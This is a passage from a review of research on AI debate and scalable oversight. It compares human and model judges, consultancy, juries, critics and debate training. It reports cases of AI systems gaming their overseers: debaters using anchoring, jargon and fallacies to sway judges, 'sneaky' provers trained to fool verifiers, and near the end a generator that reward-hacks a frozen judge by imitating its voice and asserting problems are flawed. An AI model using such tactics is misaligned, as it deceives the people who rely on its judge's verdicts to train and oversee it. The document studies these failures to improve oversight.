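Before reading anything, each judge chose between two general claims about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The judge then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. This let Carro and colleagues balance the numbers of judges who began with right and wrong general beliefs, and see which way each judge's opinion shifted.

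These debates had no verified quotes. In one, the honest debater defended the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the dishonest debater defended the false statement that it funded research into such flights and then gave up on them. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The dishonest debater argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist. This argument is weak because it reasons correctly from a false premise. But a judge who had never heard of Concorde would have had to rely on the debaters' own claims to decide which premise was false.

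The table compares debate with consultancy. The last two columns convert the published percentages into numbers of people.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong judges who became right | Right judges who became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 judges) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy (80 judges) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it makes debate look somewhat better than it was. The debate group started below chance, which left more mistakes to correct, and its final accuracy is only nine points higher than the consultancy group's. The last two columns are better evidence. Debate corrected 35% of the judges who began wrong and misled 11% of those who began right. Consultancy changed about two-fifths of the answers, whether judges began right or wrong. If half the judges had been right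 at the start, the same rates would have given 62% accuracy after debate and 49% after consultancy.

This suggests that a false case can be very persuasive when nobody answers it, and much less so when somebody does. In the consultancies, models moved about as many judges away from the truth as towards it, so they showed no sign of arguing worse when they argued against their own knowledge. Such a handicap would have made debate look safer than it is.

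Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although their accuracy didn't improve, and from 58 to 68 after debate. An overseer who chose between the methods by how confident the judges felt would have chosen consultancy, the worse one.

Judges who started with a mistaken general belief improved more than the others. Their accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%, while the accuracy of those who started with a correct belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither rise is statistically significant by itself, and the first group still did worse than chance after the debate. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question about a related statement. They were right 58% of the time, which could also be due to chance.

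The statements deserve some caution because Carro and colleagues wrote them without having experts check them. One general claim they count as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is at least debatable. Mistakes like this would put some judges in the wrong group, though they wouldn't necessarily affect the specific statements.

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to weaker language models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no clear change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first. After a debate, it was right 68% of the time when the correct side came first and 27% when it came second.

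When the researchers instructed models to hold a mistaken general belief, most kept giving wrong answers after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if given strong enough reasons, so these results may partly measure how each model resolved that conflict. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The models without assigned beliefs could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little.

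### Systematic errors and juries

Taking a majority vote of several judges can correct individual mistakes, but whether it does depends on why the judges make them. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of seven 87%. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, seven are no better than one. If their errors are independent but each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right even less often, 35% of the time.

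*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) considers shared errors in recursive protocols, of which prover-estimator debate is one example. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. It also argues that a judge's average accuracy isn't enough, because a debater may be able to steer the debate towards claims the judge gets wrong.

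Adding judges who share a mistaken belief won't help against such a debater. If nobody on the jury knows that integers can overflow, for instance, it needs a programmer who does.

The human judges benefited from voting. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted their answers as votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study.

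The judges in these groups never met, because the researchers formed the groups after collecting the answers. The result is also close to what would be expected from majority voting, since three independent judges who are each right 58% of the time produce a correct majority about 62% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence may add a little, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis.

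In another experiment, group discussion didn't make judges more accurate. They read a debate individually and then talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. About as many judges abandoned right answers as wrong ones.

Panels of language models behaved differently. Carro and colleagues gave some panel members a correct general belief and others a mistaken one, so that either group could be in the majority. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges often gave in to the majority. Minority judges gave in more often when they were right (25.8% in panels of three and 16.5% in panels of seven) than when they were wrong (17.7% and 8.6%). Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in these panels, which would be a problem for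 the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

The evidence for that suggestion is weak. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the models may have held the mistaken beliefs more firmly. The discussions between people showed no similar pattern. The pattern also reversed in panels that mixed several models, where minority judges with the wrong answer changed their answers more often. In mixed panels of seven, this contrast with the uniform panels was statistically significant, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those panels also gave their members different demographic identities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

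This is only a first test of the theory about juries. It supports the prediction that extra judges don't help when they share a mistake, because panels with a mistaken majority were usually wrong whether they had three members or seven. But a jury would have to withstand debaters who look for a mistake that all its members share. The debaters here couldn't do this, because they had to defend fixed statements and didn't know what the judges believed.

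### Debates written to exploit the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side tactics that might sway a judge. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often blamed. Each side made an opening statement of facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The models could interpret the story's facts freely but were told not to invent any. The judges never saw the story.

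For each story, the researchers produced an ordinary debate and sixteen versions in which one side used one of four tactics:

- *Anchoring:* the debater keeps returning to one fact from the opening and treats it as the standard for judging everything else.
- *Verbosity:* the debater gives an additional reason, with its own supporting facts.
- *Jargon:* the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
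- *Fallacies:* the debater connects the facts to the conclusion with bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.

Each of 369 people read one debate and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right. Averaged over the four tactics, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and there was no evidence that they differed.

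The 8.6-point estimate is half the difference between how often people chose the first speaker when the first speaker used a tactic (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). In the ordinary debates, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. These figures suggest that the tactics worked well for the second speaker and not at all for the first, but only 72 people read an ordinary debate. That is too few to conclude that the tactics help only one speaker, because the 70.8% could easily be ten points too high. Still, the 8.6-point average is clearly imprecise. It also treats the verdicts as independent, although they came from only 68 debates about four stories.

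Liu and colleagues also selected the manipulated debates for their effect. They showed each one to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it. Otherwise they wrote a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure how much a typical speech gains from jargon or extra length. The selection makes the experiment more relevant to training, which also keeps whatever sways the judge, though training would try far more versions.

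A more serious problem with treating this as a test of debate is that the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal but left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent therefore never pointed out a false choice, translated the jargon or objected to the anchor. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judges even when an opponent has the opportunity to respond, but no opponent in their experiment could respond to the manipulation. The experiment shows what these tactics can do when they go unchallenged. It is still unknown how much of the effect would remain after a good reply.

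The judges also had trouble with the cases themselves. Based on the combined published figures, about 51% of them chose correctly, both in the ordinary debates and in the manipulated ones. Style may sway people who are close to guessing more easily than people who have good evidence. This could be why high confidence was a sign of a correct choice in the experiment by Carro and colleagues but not here, where the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

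Liu and colleagues also report an advantage for speaking first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so their results can't separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories. The debater accusing the culprit spoke first in the two stories that people solved most often.

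After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the biased side. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time. Recognising the tactic may have protected them, or they may have called the side biased because they had already rejected it. Almost half the judges who read an ordinary debate also reported bias. Familiarity with a tactic made no difference to whether a judge chose the side using it.

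Nine of the judges who explained their decisions mentioned a contradiction or inconsistency, and all nine were right. Eight of them had read a manipulated debate, and only two of those eight chose the manipulated side, compared with 63% of the others who gave reasons. But all nine had read the same story, which was the easiest of the four, so these results don't establish that looking for contradictions protects judges from rhetoric.

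### Did weak arguments win?

None of these experiments measured the strength of the arguments. Michael et al. and Carro et al. compared a side defending a true answer with a side defending a false one. But the side with the true answer doesn't always make the stronger argument, since some honest debaters missed the best evidence. When a judge chose wrongly, the results don't show whether a weak argument beat a strong one or the honest side didn't offer a strong one. The researchers also didn't remove the weak arguments from any debate to see whether the verdict changed.

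The fallacies that Liu and colleagues introduced come closest to a direct test of whether judges penalize bad reasoning. Adding them made one side's reasoning worse without changing the facts, the conclusion or the opponent's speeches. If judges reliably penalized bad reasoning, that side should have lost votes, but it gained about 7 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 18. So these fallacies probably did their side little harm, at least when the opponent didn't mention them.

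That result comes from 76 judges, and the selection process made it more likely. The researchers rewrote any version that turned one of the six models against the fallacious side, so human judges never saw the fallacies that backfired most obviously. Both sides also had to score at least 27 out of 30 from an AI grader on a rubric that included logic and use of evidence, which left the fallacies that sounded reasonable.

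The verbosity result is harder to interpret. An additional reason based on real facts in the story differs from the irrelevant details that produce the dilution effect. If it gives the accusation some support, a judge should become slightly more confident in the accusation, so part of the 11-point shift may be sensible. The estimate is in the opposite direction from the results of studies in which extra reasons made a case less convincing. This fits the suggestion that people add up arguments when they compare two cases side by side, though the interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 22.

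One of the four stories happens to contain a clear contrast between strong and weak evidence. In it, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The evidence against Fiona, the thief, includes marks from pointed heels in the carpet. The evidence against the other suspect, a retired colonel, includes the large pockets of his baggy suit. The pockets are weak evidence because they show only that he could have hidden a necklace, and so could anyone with a handbag.

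Of the 34 judges who said they had relied mainly on physical evidence, the stronger kind in this story, 29 accused the right person, compared with only 4 of the other 16. One judge wrote that the pockets gave the colonel a better opportunity than the carpet marks gave Fiona. A weak argument seems to have misled several of the judges who did not rely mainly on physical evidence. But the judges explained their reasons after choosing, and someone who had already decided to accuse Fiona would naturally mention her heels.

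## Experiments with language models as judges

Experiments with human judges are small because every verdict takes a person several minutes. Language models can judge thousands of debates, and researchers can give the same debate to several judges. Most experiments with model judges pair strong debaters with a weaker judge, to imitate a person supervising a more capable system. Researchers did not train any of the debaters discussed here on the judge's verdicts, although they sometimes generated several arguments and kept the best one.

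### Selecting persuasive arguments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used hidden stories and verified quotes, as Michael and colleagues had. Two copies of a model defended different answers for three rounds. With debaters based on GPT-4-Turbo, judges were right this often:

| | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
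|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters get better at winning. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a second model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive argument. Twenty debaters of varying skill then played a tournament, and each received two Elo ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect answers. (Elo ratings come from chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.) Debaters did better with correct answers. When debaters were more persuasive, this advantage was larger and judges were more accurate. In consultancy, however, selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants with wrong answers more, and judges became less accurate.

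Best-of-N selects the argument that most impresses the judge, whether or not it is true. Both sides had the same number of attempts, so if persuasive weak arguments were easier to find than persuasive strong ones, the dishonest side should have gained more from its extra attempts. Instead, the honest side gained more. If this debate result held generally, it would be strong evidence against the worry about weak arguments.

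The hidden story makes it hard to generalise from this. An honest debater can usually find a verified quote that supports the right answer. Picking the best of 16 attempts probably means, in large part, picking the best quotes, and the right answer has more good quotes to choose from. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings with verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a story that the judge couldn't check. They also note that models trained with RLHF tend to argue poorly for wrong answers, so a model trained to deceive might do better.

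When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common cause was weak arguments from the honest side, usually badly chosen quotes. Michael and colleagues saw something similar with human debaters. In these cases, the honest side hadn't given the judge a strong argument to choose over a weak one.

### When the judge can read everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Three tasks included an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and usually differed from them only in being a less capable model.

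On the three tasks with articles, judges were more accurate with debate than when answering alone, but less accurate than when they could read the article. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage over answering alone or none. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider that an easy comparison, since the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. Best-of-N sampling had little effect on the results. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies. One possible reason for the modest results is that developers train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates.

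Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, the judge was as likely to believe the model when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. With an opponent, the judge became much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting correct ones.

A judge can mistakenly accept a weak defence of a wrong answer or a weak criticism of a right one. An opposing debater should make the first mistake rarer but also makes the second possible. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

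### Counting both kinds of mistake

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, counted them separately. In their debates, a proposer model writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Both then make further speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so no model has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

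The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The table gives each kind of mistake as a percentage of all answers judged.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Accepted a wrong answer, consultancy → debate | Rejected a right answer, consultancy → debate | Share of debate errors that accepted a wrong answer |
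|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 67% |

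Debate helped in the top three rows and made no significant difference in the other two. Accepting a wrong answer was a more common mistake everywhere than rejecting a right one, even though most answers were right. For example, about 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly three-fifths of the wrong programs after consultancy and a third after debate, but rejected about 5% of the right ones in either format.

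A proposer's defence can help a judge recognise correct answers but also make wrong ones more convincing. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions without any discussion, it rejected a right answer 21.0% of the time and accepted a wrong one 16.0% of the time. After hearing the proposer's defence, it rejected a right answer only 2.5% of the time but accepted a wrong one 27.7% of the time.

Critics seldom objected to right answers in the puzzle debates (0.8% and 1.7% of all debates), but did so more often in the code debates (3.0% to 10.7%). Such objections made up about 3% of Gemini's objections on puzzles and about a third of the smaller Qwen critic's on code. Elasky and colleagues think the task explains much of the difference. A made-up rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples, but a made-up account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge who doesn't run it.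 In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out the line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace.

Weak defences of wrong answers are the larger problem for the stronger models, and on puzzles they are almost the only problem. Weak criticisms matter more on code, especially with less capable critics. When the smallest judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, it rejected right programs about as often as it accepted wrong ones. Adding the later speeches changed 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. It then rejected fewer right programs and accepted more wrong ones, and its total error rate barely changed.

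Critics probably didn't oppose many of the wrong answers that judges accepted in debates. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic endorsed a wrong answer in 8.3%, 20.2% and 7.2% of debates, and judges accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rates. A critic who misses a flaw leaves even a weak defence unchallenged, much as Khan and colleagues' honest debaters did when they chose poor quotes.

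Elasky and colleagues argue that when a judge's verdicts are used as the training reward, accepting wrong answers is the worse mistake because it teaches a model to produce flawed work, while rejecting a right answer only withholds reward. This argument is reasonable if the mistaken rejections are scattered. But if critics can reliably discredit one kind of right answer, training would teach the proposer to avoid such answers.

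### When a critic helps

Debate helped in these experiments only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. All the debater models, including those in these two pairings, were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

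In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the size of debate's advantage over consultancy depended a lot on details of the setup. They scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The original judge, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 0.14 higher after debate than after consultancy. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same transcripts, the advantage fell to 0.03, because it did much better than the original judge after consultancy and about the same after debate. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also halved the advantage, to 0.07.

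Elasky and colleagues add the further condition that the judge has to check what the critic says. One programming problem was to build a tree with n points in which the sizes of all the branches, counted from each point downwards, add up to s. The program rejected any s below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. For three points the minimum is 5, so the program wrongly tried to build trees with totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic stated the correct minimum, the judge wrote its own test, which the program failed.

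The gpt-oss judge handled a good criticism much worse. The critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was 0, but misstated what the program would print. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

According to Claude Opus, which reviewed the transcripts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of correct verdicts after debate. No person checked Claude Opus's labels. The weaker critics and the less careful judges also occurred in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from five pairings which factor matters more.

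*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later forum post by the same team, is less confident that the judges were checking. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The post says the judge was probably just accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. The critic may also have made its mistakes on harder problems, which would exaggerate the difference. But if the judge mostly copies the critic, the improvement in its verdicts is little evidence that it can tell strong arguments from weak ones.

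The post also adds mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight pairings, five of which improve with debate. On these problems, consultancy, in which only the proposer argues, lowered the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 from 0.641 to 0.535, and debate raised it to 0.690. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate. This pairing counts as one of the five successes, although debate did no better than giving the judge no arguments.

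A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards judges who accept and reject in more even numbers. The team replied with plain accuracy figures, which still showed gains of 8 to 11 percentage points in the three original successes and smaller gains in mathematics. The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an adversary. A critic required to attack every solution would produce many more weak criticisms of right answers.

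Some judges may do better without debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The weakest judge may have found an agreed answer easier to check than two opposing cases, which would fit the poor results Carro and colleagues had with the small model Gemma-3-4B. However, these figures come from one pair of debater models, and if both models agree on a wrong answer, neither will object to it.

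### Critics who have to object

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested critics that weren't allowed to agree. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. Each problem took 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, which explains the small sample. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was right, and the researchers measured whether the solutions it rated highest were right.

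When the judge saw only the solutions to programming problems, picking the highest-rated solution from a larger sample raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of chosen solutions that were correct. Selection alone was enough to produce this judge hacking. Adding a critic fixed it on the programming problems and reduced it on proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Giving the proposer extra thinking time instead of a debate didn't prevent judge hacking on the programming problems, but it worked better than debate on the Lean proofs.

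A critic who attacks every solution can still help, because selection depends only on how the solutions compare. Suppose the judge initially gives a right solution 80% and a wrong one 85%. If a weak criticism lowers the right solution to 60% and a strong one lowers the wrong solution to 20%, the right solution now scores higher and is selected. Weak criticisms of right answers do harm only when they lower the judge's estimate as much as strong criticisms of wrong answers do.

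Arcadia Alignment also tried keeping the most damaging of up to ten criticisms. This was not significantly better than using a single criticism, but there were too few problems to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Better critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly by producing an input on which the program seemed to fail.

One of these successes was partly luck. The program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. The correct value is 5, since one step reaches the end of an arm and getting from there to the other end takes four more on average. One critic also calculated 6, found no error in this case, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another critic calculated 4, and the judge's confidence fell to 0. The judge was right to reject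 the program but did so because of a weak argument, since the
second critic's answer was also wrong and just happened to differ from the formula's.

The critics' weak arguments also discredited their strong ones. Arcadia Alignment turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, so a critic would often announce several flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one. By then the judge was less likely to accept it. A critic that could reason privately, or one trained by reinforcement learning, might discard its bad objections before the judge saw them.

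### A few fact checks

Letting the judge check facts made it worse at judging debates in a small experiment posted on a forum, although fact-checking might be expected to expose weak arguments. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 describe three fictional worlds and write 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge couldn't read the descriptions but could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a statement from the debate. The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

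| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from misleading answers to its questions. For example, it asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no" instead, and the judge lost confidence in an honest debater whose main point was true. A better checker could prevent many of these mistakes.

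About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes are more relevant to weak arguments. In these cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and sided with that debater. Confirming that a premise is true doesn't show how much it supports the conclusion. Verified quotes have the same limitation, but in Khan and colleagues' debates, software checked every quote from both sides, while this judge could make only a few checks and often used them badly.

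The larger judge's increase, from about 6 dishonest wins to 30, is probably too big to be due to chance, even though the 318 debates cover only 106 questions. The smaller judge's increase, from 59 to 83, is less certain, and chance could explain the small differences between its original rate and its results with one or five checks. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, so checking could hardly improve its accuracy. The post gives no figures for judges who saw only the two answers, so it doesn't show how much of this accuracy came from the debates.

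With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. That is too few debates to show that the harm disappears once the judge can check enough, because a judge who was wrong 5% of the time would get through 39 debates without a mistake about one time in seven.

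## What happens when models are trained to convince a judge

Best-of-N sampling was the closest those experiments came to training, but it can only choose among arguments that a model already writes fairly often. If a model uses a trick in one speech in 1,000, a batch of 16 speeches will contain it less than 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes the trick more common each time it wins. If every round of training doubled the odds that a speech used it, the trick would appear in about half of all speeches after ten rounds. Training is therefore the most severe test of a judge, because it keeps selecting for whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

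### Debaters who learn to quote more

An early attempt to train debaters, in 2023, didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported a small improvement. Two copies of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, defended assigned answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the debate from both. They then trained the model to favour the version that left the judge more confident in the answer it was defending. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the original model sided with a consultant arguing unopposed 72% of the time.

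After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for making the judge more accurate. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing. The judge sided with them about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

Training had different effects on debaters and consultants. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers also tested the models with a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Debaters who did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was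 only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what persuaded the first judge in particular.

More quotes don't necessarily make an argument stronger. In one debate, a fully trained debater claimed that a family of space travellers had set out to make money, and quoted the grandfather boasting about the hundred million dollars he had made. The quote was genuine, but it was about a fortune he already had, not the purpose of the trip.

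Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much the opponent's replies contributed, by giving the judge different things to read.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

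Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. Replies added at most two points, and debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply, did just as well as debates with two turns. This may be because an 8B model isn't good at refuting arguments. So in this setting, a weak argument lost mainly because the other side had better quotes.

Arnesen and colleagues also give a reason why debate training might discourage repetition and baseless assertion. If these tactics work equally well for true and false answers, teaching a model to use them can't help the judge find the truth. Consultancy still rewards them, but in a debate the judge sees a baseless assertion beside an opponent's evidence, which may make the lack of support more obvious.

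### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to keep training the judge too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the sneaky prover's successes.

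According to *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, a summary of the work on OpenAI's forum, people with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. They got worse at checking the sneaky prover's, because its bad solutions had become more deceptive. Developers also need true answers to know which prover to reward, and they won't have them for the questions they most want help with.

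Training the helpful prover to write checkable solutions also made it less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid this loss by training one model only for correctness, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. The translator has to be faithful, because if it quietly repaired or disguised a bad step, it would cause the same trouble as an assistant that improves a debater's argument before the judge scores it.

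### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger training experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team included several of the researchers behind the 2024 experiments on nine tasks. In the experiment, a generator, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, Bob, argues that her solution is wrong. A judge then decides whether her final answer is correct. One model plays both Alice and Bob, with different prompts, and learns from both roles. It reasons privately before writing, and neither the judge nor the other player sees that reasoning.

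The generator is a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not updated during training. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out problems, which resemble those in a difficult American high-school competition. The generator starts slightly below 67% but soon overtakes the judge. This setup imitates a plausible future in which an older model supervises the training of its more capable successor.

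The judge votes eight times on each transcript, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In debate training, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement. They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, where the judge reads Alice's solution without any criticism, and with a run that rewarded Alice directly for matching the true answer.

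Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on a judge's opinion and training on the truth. This percentage is less precise than it looks. The 77.3% comes from a single training run, and if the real figure were at the bottom of its 95% interval (75.9%), the same calculation would give about two-thirds. Kenton and colleagues also admit that their statistics are overconfident, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

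They consider the two-point gain less important than what happened after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy declined as training continued, even though her reward kept rising. With a critic, her accuracy levelled off. On a task without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to use.

The critic also kept the judge's verdicts informative for longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.63. If Alice learns to fool this judge, the judge may accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. It then approves 96 answers instead of 75, but its score falls to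 0.20. The score would also fall if Bob talked the judge into rejecting right answers. In the experiment, the score declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

Part of this difference may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A baseline trained just as slowly would also take longer to start fooling the judge. But Alice's accuracy had levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and from then on neither player clearly improved against slightly earlier or later versions of the other. This makes it less likely that the debaters would have shown the same decline with more training.

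### What the generator learned without an opponent

When trained without Bob, the critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. She also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

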